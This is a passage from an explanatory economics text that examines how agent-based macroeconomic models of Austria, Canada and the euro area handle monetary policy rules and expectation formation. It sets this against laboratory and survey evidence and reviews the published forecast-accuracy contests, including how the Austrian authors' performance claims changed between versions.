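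| Smoothing coefficient | 1.0028 | 0.9263 |
| Inflation weight | −17.70 | 0.32 |
| Growth weight | −40.95 | 1.30 |
| Immediate effect of inflation | 0.050 points | 0.024 points |
| Immediate effect of growth | 0.115 points | 0.096 points |

In both the working paper and the published version, the immediate effects on the interest rate are positive and fairly small. The working paper's weights are negative, but they are multiplied by 1 − s, which is also negative, so they do not imply sharp rate cuts in a boom. If both versions measure the interest rate per quarter, the working paper's coefficients turn the example's rate of 0.0025 into 0.0023, and the published ones turn it into 0.0028. A twelve-quarter forecast depends mostly on next quarter's interest rate, which the data determine much better than they determine the long-run weights.

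### An inflation weight below 1

Taylor's formula raises the interest rate by 1.5 points for each point of inflation. Standard DSGE models are usually stable only if this weight is above 1, because if the interest rate rises by less than inflation, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms, people spend more, and inflation rises further. The base model's weight is 0.32, and smoothing limits the rise in the first quarter to 0.024 points.

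Poledna and colleagues note that other estimates for the euro area in this period also tend to give a low weight to inflation and a relatively high one to economic activity. The ECB may have cared more about inflation than the low weight suggests. If it reacted mainly to the inflation it expected a year or two ahead, a regression on current inflation could easily miss much of the response.

The low weight on inflation cannot destabilise the base model because the interest rate does not affect euro-area inflation, which follows its own AR(1) equation and soon returns to its average. Treating euro-area inflation as given is reasonable for a model of Austria, which accounts for only about 3 per cent of euro-area GDP.

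A small member of a currency union has another source of stability. If its prices rise faster than its neighbours', its exports become less competitive and demand weakens. The base model leaves this out, since the volume of exports follows a separate equation and import prices rise in line with domestic ones. In the model, Austrian inflation stays under control because the formula that firms use to set prices contains no interest rate.

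The slow response would matter more when inflation is high. Between July 2022 and September 2023, the ECB raised its deposit rate from −0.5 to 4 per cent. If inflation were 1.5 per cent a quarter and growth 0.4 per cent, the rule's target with the 2010 coefficients would also be about 4 per cent a year. Starting from zero, however, the rate would reach only 1.3 per cent after five quarters. Re-estimating the coefficients on later data might speed up the response, but the regression will still tend to predict gradual change if rates moved slowly in most of the years it covers.

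### From the interest rate to GDP

GDP is the sum of household consumption, investment, government consumption and exports, minus imports. In the base model, government consumption, exports and the supply of imports follow AR(1) equations that do not include the interest rate. The government also pays a fixed average rate on its debt. The interest rate can therefore affect GDP only through households and firms.

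Households plan to spend fixed shares of their expected income on consumption and housing investment, together 101.3 per cent in the 2010 settings. They earn interest on deposits and pay it on overdrafts, but Poledna and colleagues leave this interest out of the spending decision. A higher interest rate therefore gives households no reason to save more or to postpone building a house.

In the base model, firms order capital goods based on planned output, not the cost of borrowing. In many other models, investment is one of the main ways monetary policy affects the economy, because higher rates make fewer projects worth financing.

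That leaves the interest on existing loans. The bank's markup is fixed, at 0.0293 in the 2010 settings, so a change in the policy rate applies in full to all outstanding loans at once. In reality, many loans have fixed rates. Higher interest payments reduce a firm's profits and therefore its owner's dividends, so the owner spends less.

Consider a profitable firm with a loan of €1 million. If the quarterly policy rate rises by 0.25 percentage points, equivalent to one point a year, the firm pays €2,500 more in interest each quarter. Its owner would have received about €1,411 of this after corporate tax, retained profits and income tax, and therefore cuts planned spending by about €1,430. The bank passes most of the extra interest on to depositors, who do not spend it. Firms with bank deposits earn the policy rate on them, so a rise increases their profits.

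Higher interest payments can also push a weak firm into insolvency. A new firm then takes over its capital at no cost, so the economy keeps the capacity. The new firm also takes on part of the debt, and the bank writes off the rest. Because the bank must hold capital worth at least 3 per cent of its loans, each euro of losses can reduce its lending limit by up to €33. A rate rise could therefore do more damage during a wave of bankruptcies, but the effect on production would still be indirect, because credit is not one of the four limits on a firm's output.

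### How much the rule can change a three-year forecast

The interest rate depends only on euro-area variables, which do not depend on Austria. A modeller could therefore calculate its whole path before simulating the Austrian economy, and replacing the Taylor rule with that path would leave every Austrian result unchanged. For an Austrian forecast, the rule is in effect a small time-series model of the Euribor. It cannot counteract an Austrian recession or boom unless the euro area is in one too.

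A rough calculation suggests that this path could reduce total spending by about 0.3 per cent of quarterly GDP. In the worked example, the interest rate after twelve quarters is 0.26 points a quarter higher than its starting value. If firms' debts, minus their deposits, equal half a year's GDP, their extra interest payments come to about 0.5 per cent of quarterly GDP. The estimate assumes that owners cut spending by 57 cents for each euro of extra interest, as in the loan example. Knock-on effects on jobs and incomes would make the fall larger, while loss-making firms would make it smaller because they have no dividends to cut.

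By comparison, the base model's RMSE for Austrian GDP twelve quarters ahead is about 3 per cent. An additional error of 0.3 per cent, unrelated to the model's other errors, would raise that RMSE by only about 0.5 per cent of its value. If the model already tended to overpredict or underpredict GDP, a 0.3 per cent shift could change the RMSE by up to 10 per cent of its value. Even that would be hard to detect in a few dozen overlapping forecasts.

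In the Austrian study, Poledna and colleagues found that the base model predicted the Euribor about as accurately as an AR(1) model, with an RMSE within 4 per cent of the AR(1) model's at every horizon. The DSGE model's Euribor errors were roughly two and a half to three times as large, but its GDP errors stayed within 9 per cent of the AR(1) model's. Because households and firms in a DSGE model respond to interest rates, this also suggests that accurate interest-rate forecasts mattered little for predicting GDP in that decade. However, interest rates were low throughout, and the result could be different in a period with larger changes.

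### A central bank that reacts to its own economy

Canada has its own currency and central bank, so the Bank of Canada's model needs a different rule. Hommes, He and colleagues, in *CANVAS*, replace euro-area data with the inflation and growth that the model's agents expect for Canada:

r(t) = s·r(t−1) + (1 − s)·[r* + π* + u·(πᵉ(t) − π*) + v·gᵉ(t)]

The inflation target π* stays at 2 per cent a year. The program re-estimates the other four coefficients every quarter from Canadian growth, inflation and the policy rate. Meligrana and colleagues' open-source version, ModelCANVAS, does the same. Outsiders can use it to study the rule, since the Bank of Canada has not released its own code.

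A regression finds the coefficients that best describe past decisions, whether or not those decisions were good. Hommes and colleagues describe this as a central bank learning the optimal policy parameters, but it is closer to imitation. Once the simulation starts, the rule itself generates the new interest rates, so they add little information about how a central bank should behave.

The Taylor rule in CANVAS creates a feedback between learned expectations and monetary policy. If Canadian output falls, agents expect lower growth, the central bank reduces the interest rate, and firms pay less on their loans. Changing the expectation rule therefore also changes monetary policy, whereas in the Austrian model the two rules operate separately.

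The interest rate still has a limited effect on spending, because loan rates, household spending and firms' investment follow much the same rules as in the Austrian model. CANVAS also has no mortgages, although mortgages and other borrowing secured on homes make up more than 80 per cent of Canadian household debt. Hommes and colleagues acknowledge that this understates the spread of shocks to household consumption. In an extension, they are using survey data on household spending and finances to add more varied households.

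### Forecasting and policy analysis

To forecast GDP, a model needs only an interest-rate path close enough to the one that occurs. To analyse policy, a modeller has to estimate what would happen if the central bank chose another path. One way is to raise the rate by one percentage point, repeat the simulation with the same random draws, and compare GDP in the two cases. The result depends on the links between interest rates and spending, which may contribute very little to forecast accuracy.

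A model can therefore forecast GDP well and still be a poor guide to setting interest rates. If it leaves out mortgages and the effect of borrowing costs on investment, it will probably underestimate the effect of a rate rise. This error would hardly show in forecasts for a decade when rates were low and fairly steady.

The Bank of Canada uses CANVAS to produce both projections and alternative scenarios. Hommes and colleagues mainly apply it to the COVID-19 pandemic, studying how rising costs and inflation expectations reinforced each other. For this kind of work, CANVAS has an important advantage over the base model because its firms adjust prices in response to demand. A firm with unsold goods cuts its price if that price is at or above its competitors' average, and a firm with more demand than supply raises its price if it is below that average. A higher interest rate can therefore lower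 inflation by weakening demand. The base model lacks this effect because weak demand does not lead its firms to cut prices.

Neither model can show the effect of a credible announcement, because agents learn from past output and inflation and know nothing about the central bank's rule or plans. If the bank promised to keep rates high until inflation fell, agents' expectations would change only after the higher rates had affected output or inflation.

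## Do people forecast this way? Experiments and surveys

Part of the case for AR(1) learning is that many people in laboratory experiments forecast with rules about as simple. Experiments and surveys show that people rely heavily on recent values. But people also follow trends, disagree with one another and change their method when it stops working. In the base model, all agents use one rule and share one forecast.

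### Paying people to forecast

In a learning-to-forecast experiment, participants repeatedly predict a variable such as a price or an inflation rate, and earn more the closer they get. A computer averages their predictions and uses the average to calculate the actual value. Participants therefore affect the value they are forecasting, as people do in a real economy, but in the experiment the researcher knows the equations.

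The results depend on the direction of this feedback. Feedback is negative when, for example, farmers who expect a high price plant more and the price falls. It is positive when investors who expect a high share price buy and push it up. Experimental markets with negative feedback usually settle quickly at the price that rational expectations would give, while those with positive feedback typically keep fluctuating around it. Hommes (2021), in *Behavioral and Experimental Macroeconomics and Policy Analysis*, attributes much of this instability to participants all following the same trend. Growth forecasts in the base model are also partly self-fulfilling, so the positive-feedback experiments are more relevant to it.

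### Twenty-four small economies

In *Managing self-organization of expectations through monetary policy*, Assenza, Heemeijer and colleagues (2021) divided 144 people, mostly undergraduates, into 24 economies of six. For 50 periods, each participant forecast the next period's inflation and output gap, knowing the actual figures only up to the previous period. A perfect forecast earned 100 points and an error of one percentage point earned 50. The average participant made about €25 in two hours.

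Each economy followed three equations, which form the core of a simple DSGE model. In per cent, and leaving out small random shocks, they are

output gap = expected output gap − (interest rate − expected inflation − 4)

inflation = 0.3 × output gap + 0.99 × expected inflation

interest rate = 6 + φ × (inflation − 2), but never below zero

Each expected value is the average of the six forecasts. Participants read a description of the economy in words, but did not know the numbers or the 2 per cent inflation target. The four treatments differed only in φ, the central bank's response to inflation.

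If all six participants raise their inflation forecasts by one point, inflation rises by 0.99 points when φ is 1, so the forecasts are almost self-fulfilling. When φ is 1.5, the higher interest rate lowers the output gap by 0.33 points, and inflation rises by 0.89 points. This small difference had large effects over 50 periods.

| φ | What happened in the six economies |
|---|---|
| 1 | Four exploded, one settled away from the target, one oscillated slowly |
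| 1.005 | Three exploded, one oscillated, one settled away from the target, one reached it |
| 1.015 | Five oscillated fairly close to the target, one settled away from it |
| 1.5 | All six reached the target |

In one of the exploding economies, inflation had reached about 40 per cent when a participant predicted −100 per cent to break the trend.

### Which rules fitted the forecasts

Assenza and colleagues picked out four common rules from the individual forecasts. The last column of the table gives each rule's forecast after inflation rises from 2 to 3 per cent, assuming the long-run average and the participant's previous forecast were both 2 per cent.

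| Rule | Formula | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.65 × last value + 0.35 × previous forecast | 2.65% |
| Weak trend-following | last value + 0.4 × last change | 3.4% |
| Strong trend-following | last value + 1.3 × last change | 4.3% |
| Anchoring and adjustment | midpoint of last value and long-run average + last change | 3.5% |

An AR(1) rule with an average of 2 and a slope of 0.5 would give 2.5 per cent. It has no term for the last change, which three of the four rules use.

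Participants also changed rules during the experiment. To describe this, Assenza and colleagues used a switching model, an approach that Ridolfi (2024), in *Behavioral Macroeconomics*, traces to work by William Brock and Cars Hommes in 1997. Each rule earns points for accuracy on the same scale as the participants, and a rule's total is its latest score plus 0.7 times its previous total. The weights of the rules then follow

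new weight = 0.9 × old weight + 0.1 × exp(0.4 × total) / sum of exp(0.4 × total) over all rules

For example, suppose two rules have equal weights and equal past totals. If one now misses by 0.1 points and the other by 0.2, they score 90.9 and 83.3, and the better rule's weight rises from 50 to about 55 per cent. A rule that keeps forecasting more accurately can gain most of the weight within a couple of dozen periods. In one exploding economy, the strong trend-following rule reached a weight of about 90 per cent. Where inflation converged, the adaptive rule gradually gained weight because the trend-following rules kept overshooting.

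The next table gives the mean squared error of one-period-ahead predictions of inflation in the experimental economies.

| Model of expectations | φ = 1 | φ = 1.005 | φ = 1.015 | φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | 3.41 | 5.85 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Adaptive only | 61.70 | 47.99 | 4.35 | 0.37 |
| Weak trend-following only | 19.17 | 12.15 | 1.59 | 0.09 |
| Strong trend-following only | 1.16 | 3.60 | 2.05 | 0.21 |
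| Anchoring and adjustment only | 58.79 | 30.22 | 2.36 | 0.20 |

Switching predicts better than any one rule in the two more stable treatments. In the other two, strong trend-following alone predicts inflation better, because participants joined the trend faster than the switching model allows. The researchers took the switching parameters from an earlier experiment on asset prices rather than tuning them to these data, but they chose the four rules after looking at these participants' forecasts.

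Assenza and colleagues did not test a learned AR(1) rule, so their experiment cannot show that switching describes people better than the base model's assumption does. With a slope of 1 and no constant, an AR(1) rule repeats the last value, which would probably put it between the adaptive and weak trend-following rules. The scores suggest that such a rule would do adequately in a stable economy but poorly in an unstable one.

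### One learned rule or several

Other experiments give more support to a single learned rule. In *Experimental Evidence on the Persistence of Output and Inflation*, Adam (2007) found persistent cycles that would not occur under rational expectations. Adam explained them with a restricted perceptions equilibrium, in which people make the best forecast a simple formula allows. A behavioural learning equilibrium is based on much the same idea.

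Petersen (2014), in *Forecast Error Information and Heterogeneous Expectations in Learning-to-Forecast Experiments*, found that participants used many different rules, but that constant-gain learning described their forecasts best. Under constant-gain learning, people correct their beliefs by a fixed fraction of their latest error, so old data gradually lose influence. Agents in the base model weight every quarter since 1997 equally, which makes them slower to adjust when the economy changes.

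Agent-based models can include switching between rules. *Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model* (2026) examines a model whose firms choose among the four rules above and a naive rule that repeats the last value. But each added rule has coefficients that the modeller must choose, and switching needs three more, which is partly why Poledna and colleagues used only one rule. The Bank of Canada team also used one rule in CANVAS, although the team cites the Amsterdam experiment and two of its members, including Hommes, have long worked on expectations.

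### What surveys add

Students forecasting an artificial economy may behave differently from households and firms. *On the external validity of experimental inflation forecasts* (Cornand and Hubert, 2020) compares more than 38,000 forecasts from five experiments with US survey data from 1987 to 2017. It regresses each group's inflation forecasts on the previous inflation rate and output gap, which is close to estimating an AR(1) rule directly.

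| Forecasters | Weight on previous inflation | Variation explained | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory participants | 0.96 | 85% | 0.46 points |
| Professionals, four quarters ahead | 0.47 | 45% | 0.84 points |
| Households, one year ahead | 0.25 | 38% | 0.87 points |
| Economists in the Livingston survey, one year ahead | 0.18 | 24% | 1.16 points |

All four groups use past inflation, but outside the laboratory it explains less than half of the variation in forecasts. In the household equation, a rise in inflation from 2 to 4 per cent raises expected inflation only from 2.9 to 3.4 per cent. Laboratory participants see little besides a few past series on a screen, so they may rely on those series more than people do in daily life.

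Poledna and colleagues say that their agents' forecast errors average zero and do not persist. The data also conflict with both of these properties. Households overpredicted inflation by 0.41 points on average over three decades. The correlation between one error and the next was 0.61 for professionals' forecasts of next quarter's consumer-price inflation and 0.54 in the laboratory.

Respondents also disagree widely. According to the literature review in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), models of one typical household miss the most notable patterns in household expectations. One reason is that households buy different things, and poorer families have often faced higher inflation. The base model's shared forecast is easier to defend as an average across groups. *The Inflation Attention Threshold and Inflation Surges* (2023) cites evidence that managers and other people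 have similar average expectations of inflation and unemployment and respond similarly to new information.

### Reactions to news

Forecasters under-react to news if they raise their inflation forecasts and inflation still comes in higher. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) summarises a large literature in which average forecasts under-react to news about the whole economy, while individuals over-react to news about their own situation. Born, Enders and colleagues (2025), in *Firm Expectations and News*, found both patterns among Italian and German firms. They attribute them to an "island illusion", in which firms underestimate how much the wider economy affects them. Firms in the base model do nearly the opposite, since they rely only on the economy-wide forecast.

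Individual forecasters can over-react to news even when their average forecast under-reacts to it. Suppose some news justifies raising a forecast by one point, but only half of forecasters notice it, and they raise theirs by 1.5 points. The average forecast then rises by only 0.75 points.

Under-reaction does not appear in every sample. Cornand and Hubert found no significant link between professionals' forecast errors and their latest change in forecast, while some experiments showed under-reaction and others over-reaction. Their test was rough because laboratory participants usually forecast each period only once, so the researchers had to compare successive forecasts for different periods instead of two forecasts for the same period.

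Cai (2025), in *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle*, found a pattern that fits the AR(1) rule better. After oil supply news raised oil prices by 10 per cent, professional forecasters expected output to stay near its current level. Suppose output is 0.2 per cent below normal at first, 0.6 per cent below after a year, and 0.2 per cent below after two years. Forecasters who expect each shortfall to last would underestimate the shortfall at the end of the first year and overestimate it at the end of the second. Apart from trend growth, an AR(1) rule in log levels with a slope near 1 gives the same forecasts. When Cai put survey expectations directly into standard models with varied households, the models reproduced the slow response of consumer spending.

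### Experience and announcements

People also learn from different periods of history. Stevanović (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, reports that Americans over 60, who had lived through the 1970s inflation, expected higher inflation from early 2021, while younger people's expectations stayed low. Forecasting models also underpredicted inflation, because the data used to estimate them came mostly from calm decades. Re-estimating them on data from the 1970s was one of three adjustments that closed much of the gap. In the base model, agents' forecasts don't draw on the 1970s, even for agents who are 70 years old.

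In *Lifetime Memories of Inflation*, Salle, Gorodnichenko and Coibion (2023) found that people who remembered earlier falls in inflation had markedly different views of how long the current episode would last. Showing people such episodes strongly lowered their inflation expectations on average, and many still recalled the information months later. An AR(1) rule, which uses only past data, cannot reproduce this.

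The experiments in Cornand and Hubert's sample also suggest that people rely less on past inflation when the central bank announces its inflation target. The weight on previous inflation was 0.98 and 1.12 in two experiments that did not reveal the target, 0.69 in one that announced it in half of its treatments, and 0.37 in one that always announced a target or a target range. The experiments differed in other ways, including the size of the shocks, so announcing the target may explain only part of the gap. Announcements also need to be believed. Ridolfi's review describes models in which a central bank's promises about future interest rates fail to stabilise the economy if people do not fully trust them.

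For forecasts of one to three years, the missing response to announcements probably matters most when policy changes sharply. In ordinary years, recent output already reflects much of what people would learn from the news, and a persistent forecast describes the average reasonably well.

### From individual forecasts to GDP

A forecasting rule can match people's average forecast exactly even if nobody uses it. Suppose half of people expect inflation to stay at its latest rate, and the other half expect it to return to 2 per cent immediately. When inflation is 6 per cent, the two groups forecast 6 and 2 per cent, so the average forecast is 4 per cent. An AR(1) rule with a mean of 2 per cent and a slope of 0.5 also gives 4 per cent, and it matches the average forecast at every other inflation rate.

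Differences between firms' forecasts do not always affect GDP. In the base model, total planned output depends only on last quarter's demand and firms' average expected growth, weighted by demand, so giving each firm its own forecast would not change the total if that average stayed the same.

When many firms are near their production limits, disagreement about future demand lowers output, even if the average expectation stays the same. For example, two firms might each face demand for 1,000 units and be able to make no more than 1,000. If both expect no growth, they make 2,000 units together. If one expects 5 per cent growth and the other a 5 per cent fall, the average expectation is still zero growth, but the first firm makes 1,000 units and the second 950, for a total of 1,950.

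The average rule also changes when people switch forecasting rules. If the share of people who expect inflation to stay at its latest rate grows from 50 to 80 per cent, the slope of the average rule rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A single AR(1) rule estimated by regression on decades of data would adjust very slowly to such a change, so it is most likely to fail at turning points and in crises.

Conversely, a rule can describe individuals well and still predict the total badly. Errors that differ from person to person largely cancel out across millions, but shared errors remain, and positive feedback enlarges them. Suppose a variable equals a constant plus 0.9 times the average forecast, and people forecast that it will be 0.2 points above its last value. A researcher could easily overlook this optimism in survey answers that differ by several points, yet it eventually raises the variable by 1.8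 points because each increase feeds into the next forecast.

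## Forecast contests in Austria, Canada and the euro area

The base model only roughly describes how people forecast, but a model with rough assumptions can still predict GDP well. The developers have tested the base model and its descendants against standard models. They report that the agent-based model matched the standard models for Austria and Canada and beat them for the euro area. In the Austrian contest, however, a statistical model had lower GDP forecast errors than the base model at every horizon.

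### The Austrian set-up

Poledna and colleagues forecast the Austrian economy from 39 successive quarters, but all the forecasts stop at the end of 2019, so the last eleven cover fewer than twelve quarters. There are therefore 39 forecasts for one quarter ahead but only 28 for twelve quarters ahead.

The researchers compared the base model's forecasts with those of an AR(1) model, a VAR model, a DSGE model and a vector error-correction model (VECM). They re-estimated these four models every quarter on data going back to 1997. They used a single lag in the AR and VAR models because it scored best on two standard criteria that reward a close fit and penalise extra coefficients.

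The VAR model predicts growth rates from earlier growth rates and takes no account of levels. If exports have grown much faster than the euro-area economy for years, nothing in the model pulls them back. A VECM adds such a pull by measuring how far variables have moved from their usual relationship. For exports, it might contain the equations

gap(t) = log exports(t) − β·log euro-area GDP(t) − k

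export growth(t) = c + α·gap(t−1) + e(t)

where k and c are constants, β describes the long-run relationship and α the speed of adjustment. If exports are 4 per cent above their usual relationship and α is −0.25, the model lowers export growth in the next quarter by one percentage point. The Austrian VECM has eight variables and three gaps of this kind.

### GDP errors without outside information

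In the first two exercises, the models had to predict everything, including foreign trade. Poledna and colleagues report most errors as percentage gains or losses against a benchmark model. The table converts these figures into RMSEs for the level of GDP, in per cent.

| Quarters ahead | AR(1) | VAR | VECM | DSGE | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
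| 4 | 1.26 | 1.78 | 0.77 | 1.36 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 2.12 | 4.06 | 1.34 | 2.16 | 2.19 |
| 12 | 2.89 | 5.83 | 2.06 | 2.78 | 2.96 |

The base model, the DSGE model and the AR(1) model were almost equally accurate. The base model's RMSE was 1.7 per cent lower than the AR(1) model's one quarter ahead and between 1.8 and 5.5 per cent higher at the other horizons. In Diebold-Mariano tests against the AR(1) model, the base model's p-values ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 and the DSGE model's from 0.70 to 0.97.

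The base model did 13 per cent worse than the VAR model one quarter ahead and 49 per cent better after twelve quarters. The gain at twelve quarters partly reflects the VAR model's weakness at long horizons. The AR(1) model also halved the VAR model's error, and the VAR model's RMSE after twelve quarters was 19 per cent for exports and 16 per cent for imports.

None of the differences in GDP accuracy between the base model and the VAR model was statistically significant. Even the base model's 49 per cent gain had a p-value of 0.50. Twelve-quarter forecasts made in successive quarters overlap by eleven quarters, and the test period contains only three separate twelve-quarter stretches, so one unusual stretch can produce a large difference in RMSE.

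The VECM, which has no simulated households, firms or central bank, had the lowest GDP error at every horizon. Its RMSE was about 22 per cent below the base model's one quarter ahead, 42 per cent below after a year and 30 per cent below after three years. It also beat the VAR model significantly at two and four quarters, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.04. Poledna and colleagues tested the VECM and the base model against the VAR model, but not against each other, so the gap between the two could be due to chance.

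Foreign trade probably accounts for much of the VECM's lead. The base model predicts exports and imports with separate AR(1) equations, and its twelve-quarter RMSEs were about 7 per cent for exports and 8 per cent for imports, compared with less than 5 per cent for both in the VECM. These errors matter a great deal because Austria's exports equal about half of its GDP.

The base model also forecasts each industry, which a small statistical model cannot do. Poledna and colleagues compared these forecasts with those of a second VAR model, estimated on ten groups of industries. After twelve quarters, the base model had the lower error in six groups and the higher error in four. The differences were significant at the 5 per cent level only in real estate and in information and communication, where the base model did worse. Its real-estate error was 3.7 times the VAR model's. Poledna and colleagues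 expected weak results in real estate because the official figures depend partly on how statisticians impute rents. The industry forecasts may still be useful for their detail, but they were not consistently more accurate.

### When the models know foreign trade and government spending

The conditional forecasts used the actual paths of exports, imports and government consumption, so household consumption and investment were the only main components of GDP left to predict. The DSGE model used only the paths of exports and imports. The table again shows RMSEs for the level of GDP, in per cent.

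| Quarters ahead | AR(1) | VAR | VECM | DSGE | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| 12 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.11 | 0.97 | 1.26 |

The extra information improved accuracy far more than switching between the base model and the AR(1) model did. It cut the base model's twelve-quarter error by 57 per cent, from 2.96 to 1.26, and the AR(1) model's by half. It also removed the VECM's large lead. With trade known, the base model was slightly more accurate than the VECM two and four quarters ahead and slightly less accurate eight and twelve quarters ahead. This supports the view that the errors in the base model's unconditional forecasts come mainly from its trade equations, which are separate from how its agents form expectations.

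The only significant GDP comparison in this exercise favoured the DSGE model, which has rational expectations. At twelve quarters ahead, its error was 33 per cent below that of the AR(1) benchmark, with a p-value of 0.01. The base model's error was 12 per cent below the benchmark's, with a p-value of 0.65.

The DSGE model forecast GDP well but household consumption poorly. Its error for consumption was about 7.6 per cent after twelve quarters, compared with 2.2 per cent for the AR(1) model. To make the DSGE model reproduce the known paths of exports and imports, the researchers had to adjust shocks to households' preferences for consumption in Austria and the euro area, which distorted the consumption forecast. Errors in other components must have offset this one in the GDP forecast, so the model's low GDP error does not show that rational expectations forecast better.

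In the conditional exercise, Poledna and colleagues assumed constant interest rates, so the generalised Taylor rule had no influence on the forecasts. The base model still forecast about as well as its rivals, which fits the earlier calculation that the rule can change Austrian GDP only slightly. However, the exercise does not isolate the rule's effect, because the researchers fixed the interest rate and supplied the three known paths at the same time.

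Poledna and colleagues illustrate the conditional forecasts with the years 2011 to 2013. Exports fell in early 2013 as some of Austria's trading partners slowed during the debt crisis, and simulated GDP growth fell with them. The model passes a drop in exports on to GDP in a plausible way, but the researchers had supplied the drop as an input. Nearly all the data points lay inside the forecast's 90 per cent interval, which suggests that the simulated shocks were about the right size, though the evidence comes from a single starting point.

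### From "clearly outperforms" to "can compete"

Early accounts of the Austrian model made stronger claims. An abstract in the Tinbergen Institute's *TI Complexity in Economics Seminars* (2018), for a talk by Sebastian Poledna, described a version with one agent for every ten people or firms. It said the model "clearly outperforms" VAR models and autoregressive moving average models for almost all horizons and variables. An autoregressive moving average model adds past forecast errors to an AR model.

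The wording then changed more than once. In the November 2019 preprint, Poledna and colleagues wrote that the model "can compete" with VAR and DSGE models. Two library records of the 2020 working paper have different abstracts. In the January record, at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, they repeated "can compete". In the April record, at Vienna's Institute for Advanced Studies, they wrote that the model can "in the long run significantly outperform" competing models. In the 2023 article, they returned to "can compete".

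The November 2019 preprint has no significance tests, so the word "significantly" has no statistical support there. The contest also changed considerably before publication.

| | November 2019 preprint | Published article |
|---|---|---|
| Quarters forecast | 2010 Q2 to 2016 Q4 | 2010 Q2 to 2019 Q4 |
| Main variables in the VAR model | Log levels | Growth rates |
| VECM included | No | Yes |
| GDP measure in the DSGE comparison | Growth rate | Level |
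| Significance tests | None | Diebold-Mariano |
| VAR model's GDP error, 12 quarters ahead | 1.99% | 5.83% |
| Base model's GDP error, 12 quarters ahead | 1.25% | 2.96% |
| Base model's gain over the VAR model | 37% | 49% |

The base model's error more than doubled, but the VAR model's error grew even faster, so the base model's advantage rose from 37 to 49 per cent. The researchers had switched GDP, trade and government consumption in the VAR model from log levels to growth rates, which may partly explain the change, but the longer test period also affected the scores. The first contest appears to include only forecasts starting between 2010 and 2013, because the team stopped recalibrating the model at the end of 2013.

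The base model also differed between the preprint and the article. For the fourth quarter of 2010, the share of income that households spend on consumption rose from 90.8 per cent in the preprint to 93.9 per cent in the article, and the tax rate on capital formation fell from 25.2 to 8.8 per cent. The two sets of scores therefore come from different models, so the larger gain is not evidence of progress.

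The choice of GDP measure also affects how large the errors look, because errors in quarterly growth accumulate in the level of GDP. If a model predicts growth of 0.5 per cent in each of twelve quarters and the economy grows by 0.3 per cent a quarter, the growth error is always 0.2 points, but the predicted level is about 2.4 per cent too high at the end. In the preprint, the AR(1) model's twelve-quarter RMSE for growth was 0.29 points. The published RMSE of 2.89 per cent is about ten times as large, mostly because it is for the level.

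The published tests do not support the long-run claim for GDP. The gain over the VAR model is not significant, and the DSGE and AR(1) models both have slightly lower errors than the base model after twelve quarters. The phrase "can compete" is accurate if it refers to these three models.

### The Canadian contest

For Canada, Hommes and colleagues calibrated CANVAS to national balance sheets and financial flows, input-output tables, government finance statistics and the Labour Force Survey. They compared its out-of-sample forecasts with those of a VAR model and the Terms-of-Trade Economic Model (ToTEM), a DSGE model. They describe CANVAS as "competitive" with both in the version published in March 2025.

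ToTEM is a more relevant benchmark than a research model because, when Hommes and colleagues introduced CANVAS, the Bank of Canada based its projections mainly on ToTEM and the Large Empirical and Semi-structural model (LENS). Since CANVAS is about as accurate as ToTEM, the Bank could add a simulation with learned expectations to its set of models without an obvious loss of accuracy. The Bank describes CANVAS as a complement to those models.

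CANVAS differs from the base model mainly in its price and quantity rules, but comparing its forecasts with those of a VAR model and ToTEM cannot show what these rules contribute. The Bank's summary of the model links the price-setting rules to inflation, where one would expect the largest effect, but they could also affect GDP. Suppose a firm sells 1,000 units at €10 and buyers now want to spend €10,200. If the firm raises its price to €10.20, it still sells 1,000 units and real output does not change, but if it keeps the price at €10 and makes 1,020 units, real output rises by 2 per cent.

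How firms split a change in demand between prices and quantities can therefore affect a GDP forecast, though errors in either direction may partly cancel out across firms. The indirect evidence for a benefit is weak, since Wiese and colleagues calibrated their own, different model and ended up with the CANVAS-type switches off.

### A different model for the euro area

The strongest claims are about the euro area. In *Forecasting economic crises*, Hommes and Poledna (2026) report that their agent-based model beats the benchmarks in out-of-sample forecasts and predicts the start of the Great Recession without any outside shock. In the working-paper version, *Analyzing and forecasting economic crises with an agent-based model of the euro area*, Hommes and Poledna (2023) name the benchmarks as unconstrained VAR models and the DSGE model of Smets and Wouters.

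Each agent in this model represents a thousand people or businesses, and both behavioural rules are new. Agents no longer predict output from its own past alone. They use a VAR model with outside variables, and their equation for expected growth is

γᵉ(t) = exp[a₁·γ(t−1) + a₂·π(t−1) + a₃·r(t−1) + b₁·gG(t) + b₂·gX(t) + c + e(t)] − 1

Here γ, π and r are GDP growth, inflation and the three-month Euribor, gG is the growth of government consumption, gX is export growth, and e is a random shock. The equation for expected inflation has the same variables. Agents re-estimate all the coefficients every quarter.

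Agents observe the current quarter's values of the two outside variables before they make their plans. If b₂ were 0.2, an 8 per cent fall in exports would lower expected growth by about 1.6 percentage points before any firm saw its orders fall. When the modeller supplies the actual path of exports, it therefore affects the forecast through both foreign demand and all agents' expectations.

In the Austrian model, the interest rate affects GDP mainly through firms' interest payments. In the euro-area model, it can also change every firm's production plan directly, because agents use last quarter's rate to help predict growth. The central bank follows a forward-looking Taylor rule whose coefficients it learns from data. The earlier argument that the rule hardly matters for Austrian GDP does not apply to this model.

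Hommes and Poledna made several other changes. Firms subtract unsold stock from their plans:

planned output(t) = max{0, demand(t−1) × [1 + γᵉ(t)] − stock(t−1)}

This can turn a fall in sales into a larger fall in production. Suppose a firm makes 1,000 units, sells 950 and expects no growth. It has 50 units left in stock, so it plans to make 900, a cut of 10 per cent after a 5 per cent fall in demand. If demand stays at 950, the firm sells the 900 new units and the 50 in stock, then raises production to 950. If many firms made such cuts, orders and incomes would fall, which would lower demand further.

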